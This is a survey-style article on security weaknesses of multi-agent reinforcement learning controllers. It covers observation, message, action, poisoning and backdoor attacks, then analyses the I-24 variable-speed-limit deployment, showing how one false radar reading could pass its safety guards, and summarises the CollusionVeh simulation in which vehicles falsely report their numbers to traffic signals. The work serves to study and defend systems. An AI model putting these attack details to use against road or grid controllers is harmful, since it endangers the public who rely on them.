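# Security vulnerabilities of multi-agent reinforcement learning in edge computing, wireless networks and cyber-physical systems

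## Learning controllers that share a task, and where an attacker can interfere

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several controllers, called agents, learn by trial and reward to act in an environment that they all affect. Engineers have designed MARL agents for speed-limit signs, inverters that hold voltage steady on a power grid, drones, radios that share spectrum, and devices that send computing jobs to a nearby server.

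Many of these applications are cyber-physical systems, in which networked computers control a physical process such as a power grid or a road network. Others use edge computing, which processes data on servers near the devices that produce it instead of in a distant data centre. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists MARL and federated learning as ways to spread learning over many devices. In federated learning, devices train a common model without handing over their data. The paper sorts the security risks by whether participants exchange data, models, extracted knowledge or results.

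### From one agent to several

Reinforcement learning with one agent runs in a loop. At each time step $t$ the agent receives the state $s_t$ of its environment, or an observation of part of it, picks an action $a_t$ and gets back a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule that turns what the agent receives into an action is its policy, written $\pi$. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) use a self-driving car as their example. The road, the traffic signs and the other cars make up the environment, the car picks an action such as going straight, and the reward scores the result. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards,

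$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy, which then has the known weaknesses of neural networks.

The mathematical model behind this loop, the Markov decision process, rests on an assumption that fails as soon as a second learner arrives. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the theory treats the environment as stationary, so that any other agents in it must behave in a fixed way. In its place he took the Markov game from game theory. It consists of:

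- $S$, the set of states the environment can be in;
- $A_1, \dots, A_n$, one set of possible actions for each of the $n$ agents;
- $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ together;
- $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the reward that agent $i$ receives;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, as before.

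Both the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, that is, on what everyone did.

A road sign or an inverter does not receive the whole state. The partially observable stochastic game, the most general model in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), therefore adds a set of possible observations $O_i$ for each agent and an observation function that gives the probability of each observation $o_i$, given the current state and the last joint action. The policy of agent $i$ becomes $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of its observations. The policy uses this history because an earlier observation may contain information that the latest one lacks. The observation function can represent sensor noise, a limited field of view and lost messages. Messages are modelled as a type of action. Agent $i$ picks a pair $(x_i, m_i)$,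 where $x_i$ acts on the environment and $m_i$ changes only what other agents observe.

When all agents receive the same reward, this model is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) uses it as the basic description of cooperative MARL. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially, whereas the fully observed problem with one agent takes polynomial time. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on trained agents, notes that the model is also limited for security work because, with one common reward, it cannot represent an agent with hostile aims. The general game gives each agent its own $R_i$, so it can represent an attacker as an agent whose reward rises when the others' rewards fall.

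### Training together, acting apart

In centralized training with decentralized execution, a developer trains cooperative MARL agents with information from all of them, and each agent then acts on its own observations. Amato calls this the most common approach, although to his knowledge nobody has defined it formally.

One common version uses two kinds of neural network, called actors and critics. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy. A critic uses all the agents' histories to estimate how much reward the team will collect from then on. The training algorithm makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable if it led to less. MAPPO, an algorithm of this type, also limits the benefit of changing an action's probability by a large amount in one update, which keeps learning stable. After training, the agents need only their actors.

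According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training typically takes place in a simulator and execution in the actual environment. The simulator is usually inside a company or laboratory, where most outsiders can't reach it, but the trained agents may be on roadside poles and rooftops, where an attacker could get to them.

Developers often go further and give all agents the same policy network, which is called parameter sharing. This speeds up learning because every agent's experience improves the same network. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes the drawback that matching agents behave identically. The usual remedy, it says, is to add an identifier to each agent's observation so that the network can treat agents differently. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement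 Learning* (2026) argues against treating parameter sharing as harmless, because all agents update the same network and act on its decisions, however much their local conditions differ.

That work concerns learning without an attacker, but the design also suggests security problems. Corrupted experience from one agent would enter the network that all the agents use, and a false observation that misleads the network in one device might well mislead it in another. These are inferences from the design, and neither work measured them.

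With or without sharing, each agent learns in surroundings that keep changing. If every agent observes the full state, the environment that agent $i$ experiences moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. The physics $T$ may never change, yet $P_i$ changes every time another agent updates its policy $\pi_j$. An action that earned a high reward yesterday may earn a low one today for no reason that agent $i$ can observe. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it is one motive for training with information about all agents at once.

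An attacker who arrives after training does not have this difficulty. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides an open system into attackers, victims and third parties, and shows that when the victims and third parties follow fixed policies, only the attackers' policies determine how the system changes. A lone attacker then faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

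Littman ran an early experiment of this kind using simulated soccer on a four-by-five grid. He trained four players, froze each one's policy, and then trained a challenger against it. The two players trained with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, had won more than 99 per cent of their games against an opponent that moved at random, but they won none against their challengers. The other two, trained with a method designed for the worst possible opponent, won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of their games against their challengers. The game involved no cooperation, but the results gave reason to doubt success rates measured without an adversary.

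### Six points of interference

Attacks on a MARL system can be classified by where they enter the loop of observation, action and reward. Standen and colleagues covered attacks on agents in operation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also covered attacks during training and grouped attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model. Combining the two surveys gives six points where an attacker can interfere, which together make up the system's attack surface.

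| Point of interference | When it acts | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Mainly operation, also training | A sensor, the link that carries its readings, or the physical scene it measures |
| Messages | Operation, and training if agents communicate while learning | A position on the network from which to alter messages, or the ability to send ones that agents accept |
| Actions | Operation or training | The actuator, or the channel that carries commands to it |
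| Rewards and training updates | Training, including any learning after deployment | The reward signal, the stored experience, the training environment, or a place among the participants who send updates |
| The supplied policy | Planted before installation, harmful in operation | The training process, or the policy file before the operator installs it |
| A hostile participant | Mainly operation, also training | An agent of the attacker's own in the same environment |

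An attacker who can change what a sensor measures can alter an agent's observations without breaking into the system. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) likens an attacker who reads the data before changing them to a man-in-the-middle attacker on a network connection. It likens an attacker who can only inject changes to someone who spoofs a GPS or lidar sensor.

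An attacker can either send a new message or intercept a genuine one and alter it. Altering a message takes more access, but the result comes from a sender that the other agents trust. Standen and colleagues observe that agents often develop message codes that people cannot read. A human supervisor might not notice even a complete rewrite, so the attacker has less reason to keep the change small. They also expect a false broadcast to be highly effective because it reaches every agent at once, although in 2023 they had found no experiment that tried it.

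An action attack changes the agent's output command without altering its policy or observations. In Lei and colleagues' example, the car's best action is to go straight, but the attacker makes it turn right.

Poisoning, or interference with training, works more slowly and lasts longer. In the simplest case, an attacker changes the reward for a correct action from +1 to −1, and the agent learns to avoid it. Wu and colleagues describe Collective Environment Poisoning, a method by Bector and colleagues that makes small changes to the training environment to steer a whole population of learners towards behaviour the attacker chooses, without access to their inner workings. Where devices train a common model, a Byzantine agent, one that may send anything because of a fault or malice, can also submit corrupted updates. Agents that keep learning during operation can still be poisoned, so Standen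 and colleagues advise against relying on online learning as a defence until it can cope with poisoned data.

An operator who buys or downloads a policy gets whatever its supplier put into it. This may include a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

A hostile participant needs the least access of any attacker. It follows an adversarial policy, taking ordinary, permitted actions that lead the other agents into situations they handle badly. In early 2023, Standen and colleagues judged this the most feasible of the attacks they surveyed, but also the most difficult to make work and the least effective. Their examples came mostly from competitive games.

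### Small changes to observations

Observation attacks have the most developed mathematics. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the observation $o$, and the policy network receives $o + \delta$. A large change would be easy to detect, so researchers set an attack budget $\epsilon$ and require

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The symbol on the left is the size of the largest single entry in $\delta$. With a budget of 0.05, a reading of 0.60 can become anything between 0.55 and 0.65, and the same holds for every other number in the observation. Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that does most harm. A common choice, which Andam and colleagues use as their comparison, is to make the agent's best action $a^*$ as improbable as possible:

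$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \pi(a^* \mid o + \delta).$$

Trying every possible $\delta$ would take too long, so gradient methods use the fact that a neural network is differentiable. Let $J(o)$ be a loss that grows as $a^*$ becomes less probable. For each entry in the observation, the gradient $\nabla_o J$ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step that uses the whole budget, $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o J(o))$, which moves each entry by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction the gradient gives.

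Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time,

$$o_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{ o_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_o J(o_k)) \right\},$$

where $\mathrm{Clip}$ pulls any entry that has moved too far back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and keeps it within the range that the sensor can produce. PGD costs more computation and usually finds a more harmful change.

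Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across inputs. Suppose a network's score for the correct action is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every input by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which can be enough to give another action the highest score.

FGSM comes from work on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues later showed that it works on single-agent reinforcement learning if the attacker alters the observation at every time step, and subsequent attacks achieved a similar effect while altering fewer steps. With several agents, the attacker's budget also includes the number of agents it may interfere with. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) presents an attack that selects the most important agent as the attack proceeds and perturbs that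 agent's observations.

FGSM and PGD, in their plain form, are white-box attacks because the attacker needs the policy's parameters to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker does not have these parameters and usually trains a surrogate policy, either in a copy of the training environment or by imitating recorded pairs of observations and actions. The attacker computes $\delta$ on the surrogate and applies it to the real agents. This often works because different policies for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs.

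Andam and colleagues studied how little an attacker needs to know. Their Misalign attack uses only recorded observations. A neural network learns to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, and PGD then searches for changes that make this prediction fail, so that the agents' views of their surroundings no longer agree. The researchers tested the attack in simulation on teams of trained agents, over 22 tasks that included foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft battles. In several tasks it matched or outperformed attacks built on imitation, and observations from as few as 1,000 time steps could be enough. Another attack pushes the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions without reading any data.

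These results show that an attacker can succeed with less knowledge, but the attacker must still be able to write into the observations. The experiments assume this ability, and the study did not examine how anyone would gain it in a real installation.

### What one wrong action costs the other agents

Cooperation makes these problems more serious, as a small game with invented numbers shows. Two warehouse robots, A and B, can lift a heavy crate together, or each can carry small boxes alone. Each cell lists A's reward first, then B's.

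| | B lifts the crate | B carries boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts the crate | 10, 10 | −10, 4 |
| A carries boxes | 4, −10 | 4, 4 |

Suppose training has settled on the best outcome, in which both robots lift. An attacker then alters B's observations, causing B to carry boxes instead. Robot A has working sensors, an intact policy and no contact with the attacker. It lifts as trained, but because it is alone, it drops the crate and earns −10, which is 14 less than it would have earned carrying boxes. Together the robots earn −6, compared with 20 without the attack and 8 if they had never learned to cooperate.

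The same table shows the effect of poisoning. If the attacker diverts B in a fraction $p$ of the training trials, A's average reward for lifting is $10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$. When $p$ exceeds 0.3, this average is below the 4 that A can get from boxes. Robot A then learns to leave the crate alone, and if training stops there, it will keep doing so after the attacker has gone.

Real systems have many more agents and actions, and the steepness of their penalties has to be measured. When agents can largely do without one another, the values in the table vary much less, and a wrong action by one agent does little harm to the others.

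### Deployment status

How much an attack matters also depends on where the MARL system runs. It can control equipment in the field that people rely on, run on a test network of real devices that the public doesn't depend on, or exist only in simulation. Most attack research, including all the experiments described above, takes place in simulation.

Whether a system is deployed is a separate question from whether an attack on it has been demonstrated. A controller may operate on a public road while researchers have attacked only a simulated copy of it or a similar algorithm. The vulnerability of the road system is then an inference from its published design. That inference may be sound, but the operator may have range checks, authenticated links or a human supervisor that the simulation left out.

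## Speed-limit signs on Interstate 24

On 8 March 2024, a MARL system began setting the variable speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It controls 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of highway, 34 for westbound traffic and 33 for eastbound, and chooses a new limit for each every 30 seconds. More than 160,000 vehicles use the road on an average day. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first MARL speed-limit system to run in the field.

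The signs warn drivers about queues. Traffic on this stretch stops and starts in the morning rush hour, and a driver who reaches the back of a queue at 70 mph may not be able to stop in time. The system therefore lowers the limit in steps on the approach to the queue. A driver might pass signs showing 60, 50, 40 and 30 before reaching the slow traffic.

### How each sign gets its limit

Each sign is an agent. Suppose we number the signs on one side of the road against the flow of traffic, so that sign 1 is the furthest downstream and sign $i+1$ stands just upstream of sign $i$. Sign $i$ then receives the observation

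$$[\,v_i,\; c_i,\; v_{i+1},\; c_{i+1},\; a_{i-1}\,].$$

Here $v_i$ is the traffic speed at the radar sensor assigned to the sign, usually slightly downstream of it, and $c_i$ is the occupancy there, a measure of how densely vehicles fill the road. The next two entries are the same readings for the neighbouring sign upstream. The last, $a_{i-1}$, is the limit just chosen for the neighbouring sign downstream. The policy uses these five numbers to pick a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

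Within each 30-second update, the signs set their limits one at a time, moving upstream. Sign 1 goes first and has no downstream neighbour, so it uses the default maximum limit in place of a neighbour's. Each later sign receives the limit set by the sign before it. Signs don't receive sensor readings from far down the road, so information about a distant queue can reach them only through these limits.

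All the signs share one policy network. Zhang and colleagues trained it with MAPPO on eight simulated signs over seven miles, where traffic joining from a ramp caused a queue. The reward penalized high limits in congestion, encouraged smooth reductions ahead of a queue and favoured high limits when the road was clear. The researchers expected few drivers to obey the signs, so they set simulated compliance at 5 per cent. They then tested the policy on 34 simulated signs, ran it on live sensor data without letting it control the real signs, and finally let it control them.

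Real traffic did not match the simulation closely. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and ten real rush hours. The real and simulated observations differed more from each other than observations within either set did, but the policy still seldom needed correction.

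If the policy continues to learn from live data on the road, false sensor readings could poison it, with lasting effects. Both papers describe a policy trained in simulation and then installed, but the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes the software that contains the policy as "now learning from real-world scenarios". The report does not explain how, and the phrase may refer to other functions of the software or to revisions by engineers, who had issued 16 releases by December 2024.

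### The mask and the safety guards

A national standard for road signs allows the limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as traffic slows. The system enforces this with an action mask, which removes forbidden limits before the policy picks one. For sign $i$ the forbidden set is

$$\{\, a_i : a_i > a_{i-1} + 10 \,\}.$$

If the downstream neighbour shows 40, sign $i$ can show 30, 40 or 50. The rule restricts only decreases in the limit from one sign to the next, so the limit may jump from 30 back to 70 once drivers have passed the queue.

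Three safety guards can change the limit after the policy has picked it. The speed-matching guard keeps the most extreme limits close to the measured traffic speed. It replaces the policy's choice $a_i$ with

$$V_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{clip}\big(30,\ \min(a_{i-1}+10,\ f(v_i)),\ 70\big) & \text{if } a_i = 30,\\ \mathrm{clip}\big(30,\ f(v_i),\ 70\big) & \text{if } a_i = 70 \text{ and } c_i \ge c^{*},\\ a_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

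where $f$ rounds a speed up to the next multiple of 10, $c^{*}$ is an occupancy threshold, and $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps the result between 30 and 70. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass through unchanged. The corrected limit $V_i$ is what the next sign upstream receives.

The maximum-limit guard caps each sign at the highest limit allowed on its stretch. This maximum is 55 or 65 mph in some places, and operators can lower it for roadworks. The debounce guard applies when a single sign would show a higher limit than the signs on either side. It lowers that sign to the higher of its two neighbours, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50. The 2024 paper prints this rule with the lower neighbour instead, which would change the middle sign to 30. The traffic management centre's own software checks the limits against the constraints again before posting them.

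### Results in operation

The system made about 35 million decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024, by the researchers' rounded count; the data they analysed contain 34,032,683. On signs with the usual maximum of 70 mph, the guards left the masked policy's choice unchanged in 98.4 per cent of westbound decisions and 97.6 per cent of eastbound ones. During rush hours these figures fell to 93.0 and 86.5 per cent. Including signs with lower maximums reduces the all-day figures to 81.3 and 87.4 per cent, because the policy still chooses 70 mph where the rules forbid it. These percentages come from ordinary operation, so they are weak evidence of how the guards would perform on false data.

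The researchers also compared the system with the rule-based algorithm it replaced, using data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and a separate network of cameras that covers seven of the westbound signs. The older algorithm ran alongside the MARL system without controlling the signs. When drivers were about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the MARL system had posted 30 mph in 88.6 per cent of cases, while the older algorithm would have done so in 74.4 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of the MARL system's 30 mph warnings were false.

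The success rate was 98.0 per cent when the researchers checked the same MARL decisions against the radar data used to make them. The radar averages had hidden slowdowns that the cameras recorded. Checking a controller with its own sensors can therefore overstate its performance.

The crash figures are preliminary and harder to interpret. In the year after the variable limits started, crashes at times and places with a reduced limit fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14 per cent. For the year before, the researchers had to calculate when the signs would have been active. Crashes at other times rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, or 12 per cent. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The paper's abstract gives a 26 per cent reduction in the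 crash rate, which does not match its own table. That figure may come from adding the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise.

That "after" year began on 20 June 2023 with rule-based control, and the MARL policy ran the signs for only slightly more than the last three months of it. The Tennessee Department of Transportation reported the MARL phase separately. From 9 March to 31 December 2024 it counted 1,283 primary crashes, 16 per cent fewer than the average of 1,528 for the same months of 2021 and 2022. Rear-end collisions fell by 23 per cent, but crashes with serious injuries rose from 27 to 30, and the estimated cost of all crashes rose by 14 per cent.

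Even this comparison can't show that the learned policy caused the change. The same project added lane-control signs and other improvements, and the department did not want to deprive drivers of the system by switching it off for a control period. The crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, the traffic centre's database contained only 56 per cent of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the police-report database contained 45 per cent. On nearby highways, crashes rose by about 19 per cent on Interstate 65 and 9 per cent on Interstate 40 over the period of the researchers' comparison. This provides some support for a benefit on Interstate 24, but doesn't show which of the improvements there made the difference.

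The system probably still runs, although the clearest confirmation dates from 2025. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on a research network's website, reported 70 million decisions and 55 million trips in the first year. The state's July 2025 report listed the decision-support software as in full-time use. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026) repeated the crash results but did not state whether the MARL policy still sets the limits. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, describes a team that manages the corridor, which does not show whether the policy is still in use.

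### Where an attacker could interfere

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the state's report describes an attack on the system or a test of its security. The vulnerabilities below are inferences from the published design.

Four of the five numbers in each observation come from radar sensors. Every reading enters two observations, because the sign downstream also receives it as $v_{i+1}$ and $c_{i+1}$. The system averages the readings over 90 seconds, which would dilute a brief false report but not a persistent one. A large enough group of drivers could also lower a reading by passing the sensor slowly, but the warning of slow traffic would then be accurate.

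One software system, rather than the signs themselves, computes the speed limits for all 67 agents. It receives the sensor data through the traffic management centre and sends the limits back the same way, so the link to the centre carries more data than any single sensor does. An attacker who could alter the incoming data could give neighbouring signs false readings that agree with one another. Altering the limits on their way back would be an action attack, which would bypass the mask and the three guards and leave only the centre's final check.

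The same program computes both agents' speed limits and passes the downstream agent's intended limit along internally, although the design formally treats it as a message between agents. An attacker who could change that number inside the program would already have access to the software that computes every limit. The number therefore matters less as a target for attack than as a route by which an error from elsewhere can spread.

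All 67 signs share one policy, so a single release could put a corrupted or backdoored version on every sign. Before a new version controls the signs, the developers run it on live traffic data for about a month and then put it through an acceptance test. This testing should reveal a policy that behaves badly in ordinary traffic, but it might miss a backdoor triggered only by a rare combination of readings.

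Zhang and colleagues also published the deployed algorithm, a recording of a morning rush hour and instructions for reproducing the algorithm's decisions. This gives outsiders close to white-box knowledge of the policy, but no access to the sensors or the signs. Publication also helps defenders, because the policy has only five inputs and anyone can test it over a fine grid covering nearly every observation it could receive. Such a test would be impossible for a policy that takes in camera images.

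*Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (Hale, 2026) describes a project that researchers at Georgia Tech started with the transportation department of neighbouring Georgia in December 2025 to study the security of the roadside equipment itself. The project covers networked sensors, message boards and the industrial controllers that move the gates of reversible lanes. The team uses a simulated copy of the network to study how the controllers operate, and is evaluating machine-learning methods that flag irregular data. The project is preventive and concerns a different state's network, so it provides no evidence about how well Tennessee has protected its equipment.

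### How one false reading could spread

Suppose traffic flows freely at 68 mph and every sign shows 70. The sensor for sign 5 then reports 22 mph and a dense queue, and the policy chooses 30. The mask now limits the signs upstream. With sign $i$ at 30, the sign $k$ places upstream can show at most

$$\min(30 + 10k,\ 70).$$

| Sign, counting upstream | Speed reading (mph) | Limits the mask allows | Highest possible limit |
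|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 22 (false) | 30 to 70 | 70, but the policy chooses 30 |
| 6 | 68 | 30, 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 68 | 30, 40, 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 68 | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 68 | 30 to 70 | 70 |

Signs 6, 7 and 8 cannot show 70, even though their sensors are accurate. The signs are about half a mile apart, so one false reading lowers the limit along roughly two miles of clear road within a single update. The table shows the case where the policy picks the highest limit available at signs 6 to 9. It could also pick lower limits, which would extend the reduction further upstream.

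The speed-matching guard exists to prevent limits that differ greatly from the traffic speed, but here it would leave the 30 in place. Its formula for sign 5 uses $v_5$, the same false reading that misled the policy:

$$\min(70 + 10,\ f(22)) = \min(80,\ 30) = 30.$$

With the true speed, the same line would give $\min(80, f(68)) = 70$, and the guard would cancel the error before it reached sign 6. The guard also cannot correct the signs upstream. If the policy chose 30 for sign 6, the guard would raise it only to $\min(30 + 10, 70) = 40$, because the guard's formula includes the mask's rule.

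The guard would work better against an attacker who falsified only the occupancy at sign 5, or only the readings from its upstream neighbour. If the false data led the policy to choose 30, the guard would still have the true speed and would raise the limit to 70. But if the policy chose 40, the guard would not act, and signs 6 and 7 could show at most 50 and 60.

The other guards do not help in this example. A limit of 30 is legal everywhere on the road, and no sign shows more than both its neighbours. The centre's software would detect nothing wrong either, because 60, 50, 40, 30 is the same pattern the system displays ahead of a real queue.

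A false reading that hides a queue would have less effect than a false warning. Suppose sign 5 stands in the middle of a long queue and its sensor falsely reports an empty road with traffic at 68 mph. Sign 4 has accurate readings and shows 30, so the same mask rule that can spread a false warning holds sign 5 to 40. This protection disappears when the queue is so short that only one sensor detects it, as may happen just after a crash. Sign 4 then shows 70, and the mask permits 70 at sign 5. The speed-matching guard does not change that limit, because it checks a limit of 70 only when the reported occupancy reaches the threshold $c^{*}$, and the false reading shows an empty road.

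Nobody has measured how drivers would respond to such errors. If few of them obey the signs, a false 30 mph limit might slow only some of the cars and leave large differences in speed, which the system was meant to reduce.

Cameras provide a check that doesn't depend on the radar. Zhang and colleagues mention that some staff at the traffic centre already treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a possible sign of a crash and check nearby cameras. An operator who saw traffic moving freely would have reason to suspect the sensor, but by then drivers would have passed the signs showing false limits.

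Software could compare readings from neighbouring sensors sooner, since the radar units are about 0.3 miles apart. A single slow reading between two fast ones would be suspicious, but a new crash can look the same for the first minute or so. On average, the MARL system responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute, while the older algorithm took 2.15 minutes. Waiting for a second sensor to detect the slowdown would lose some of that advantage.

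## Traffic signals that rely on reports from vehicles

An adaptive traffic signal changes its timing to suit the traffic, so it needs a count of the vehicles waiting on each road. Radar, cameras or detectors in the road surface can provide this count. In a connected system, vehicles can also report their presence to a roadside unit. This saves the cost of sensors, but the signal then depends on information from drivers who each want a green light.

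### How a junction learns its timing

In MARL signal control, each junction is usually one agent. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for five closely spaced junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Each agent observes the current signal phase (the set of movements that have a green light), how long the phase has lasted, and how many vehicles are in each approaching lane. It also receives this information from neighbouring junctions. The reward combines travel time, waiting time, average speed and the number of vehicles that get through. The agents train with MAPPO and a critic that uses data from the whole network.

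The phases follow a fixed order, because drivers expect one, and the agent's action changes the length of the next green. If phase $p$ had a green of $g_p$ seconds in the last cycle, its new length is

$$g_p' = \mathrm{clip}(g_p + \Delta,\ g_{\min},\ g_{\max}), \qquad \Delta \in \{0, \pm 1, \pm\lambda, \pm\lambda^2, \pm\lambda^3\}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a green phase can grow or shrink by at most 8 seconds per cycle. Other designs let the agent pick any phase at every step, so they can respond faster.

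In simulated rush-hour traffic, the average journey took 231 seconds with this system, 266 with a standard rule-based method and 384 with a fixed timing plan. In the evening, the averages were much closer, at 124, 127 and 129 seconds.

### Deployment status

Most MARL signal control has still been tested only in simulation. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) used a traffic model of Coral Gables, Florida, and reduced delay by 4.9 to 19.9 per cent compared with signals that respond to detectors. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better results than the timing plans in use on a real corridor of seven junctions, but both systems ran in simulation. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus,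 Ter and colleagues, 2025) lists the gap between simulation and reality among the main obstacles to deployment. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), which covers a single junction, leaves imperfect data and sensor failures to future work.

*FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a partly learned signal controller used at 22 junctions in two cities, and reports a 48 per cent gain in efficiency over timings set by experts. Fixed rules choose the phase with the most waiting vehicles, and a learned policy sets only how long it lasts. Each junction acts on its own queues and is rewarded for shortening them, so the system is more like many copies of a single-agent controller than a cooperating team. It counts vehicles with radar and cameras, so it does not depend on reports from them. None of these studies describes a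 deployment of cooperating MARL signals on a public road comparable to the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24. The attacks below are therefore demonstrations on simulated designs.

### Vehicles that claim to be several vehicles

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, asked whether a group of drivers could shorten their journeys by sending false reports to traffic signals. In their simulation, every vehicle reports its presence to the next junction, but a colluding vehicle can report itself as anywhere from zero to ten vehicles.

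Suppose a signal gives green to the road with the longer reported queue, and six cars are waiting on the northern road and four on the eastern road. If one eastern car reports itself as ten cars, the reported eastern queue rises to 13 and that road gets the green. If a northern car does the same, the reported northern queue rises to 15 and that road gets the green instead, so the eastern driver gains nothing. Colluding vehicles therefore have to cooperate in some places and compete in others.

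The researchers' attack method, CollusionVeh, treats the colluding vehicles as a MARL team. Each one observes the time, its next junction, the number of vehicles in every lane approaching that junction, and how many of them belong to the group. All members receive the same reward,

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{|C_R|} \sum_{i \in C_R} \left( w_i^{t} - w_i^{t-\tau} \right),$$

where $C_R$ is the set of colluding vehicles on the road, $w_i^t$ is the time vehicle $i$ has spent waiting so far, and $\tau$ is the interval between decisions. The reward falls whenever members of the group have to wait. The vehicles share the part of the network that interprets the traffic, but each has its own layers for choosing a report. Before it decides, each vehicle also receives a summary of what the other members approaching the same junction are inclined to do.

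The simulated network was based on Monaco and had 30 junctions with signals. Of the 493 vehicles, 30 colluded. They trained for about 3,000 simulated runs against signals whose policies were already fixed, and they could not inspect those policies.

The attacked system had several learners. Qu and colleagues say little about its training beyond naming the algorithm, MA2C. In the published version of MA2C, the agents at the junctions learn simultaneously in one simulation, but each updates its own policy. Each agent receives information from its neighbours, and rewards from more distant junctions count for less. The policies were thus separate, although they had adapted to one another.

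The table gives average times in seconds over five randomly chosen groups of 30 vehicles.

| What the group reports | Group's travel time | Group's waiting time | Other vehicles' waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 83.26 | 15.33 | 25.31 |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 70.99 | 3.11 | 34.69 |
| Always ten | 69.84 | 1.95 | 37.59 |
| The number CollusionVeh chooses | 69.07 | 1.15 | 40.93 |

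CollusionVeh reduced the group's waiting time by 41 per cent, or 0.8 seconds, compared with the greedy strategy of always claiming to be ten vehicles. The greedy strategy alone achieved about 95 per cent of the saving in travel time, and it needs no training, communication or knowledge of the signals.

Other vehicles waited about 10 to 26 seconds longer on average in four of the five groups, but their waiting time fell slightly in the fifth.

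### Why larger groups gain less per vehicle

Qu and colleagues also varied the group size, using nested subsets of one set of 30 vehicles. The values in the table are calculated from their detailed results and are again in seconds.

| Colluding vehicles | Travel time if honest | Travel time with CollusionVeh | Saving per vehicle | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.01 | 69.04 | 18.97 | 95 |
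| 10 | 88.20 | 69.70 | 18.50 | 185 |
| 15 | 86.58 | 69.22 | 17.36 | 260 |
| 20 | 80.43 | 67.36 | 13.07 | 261 |
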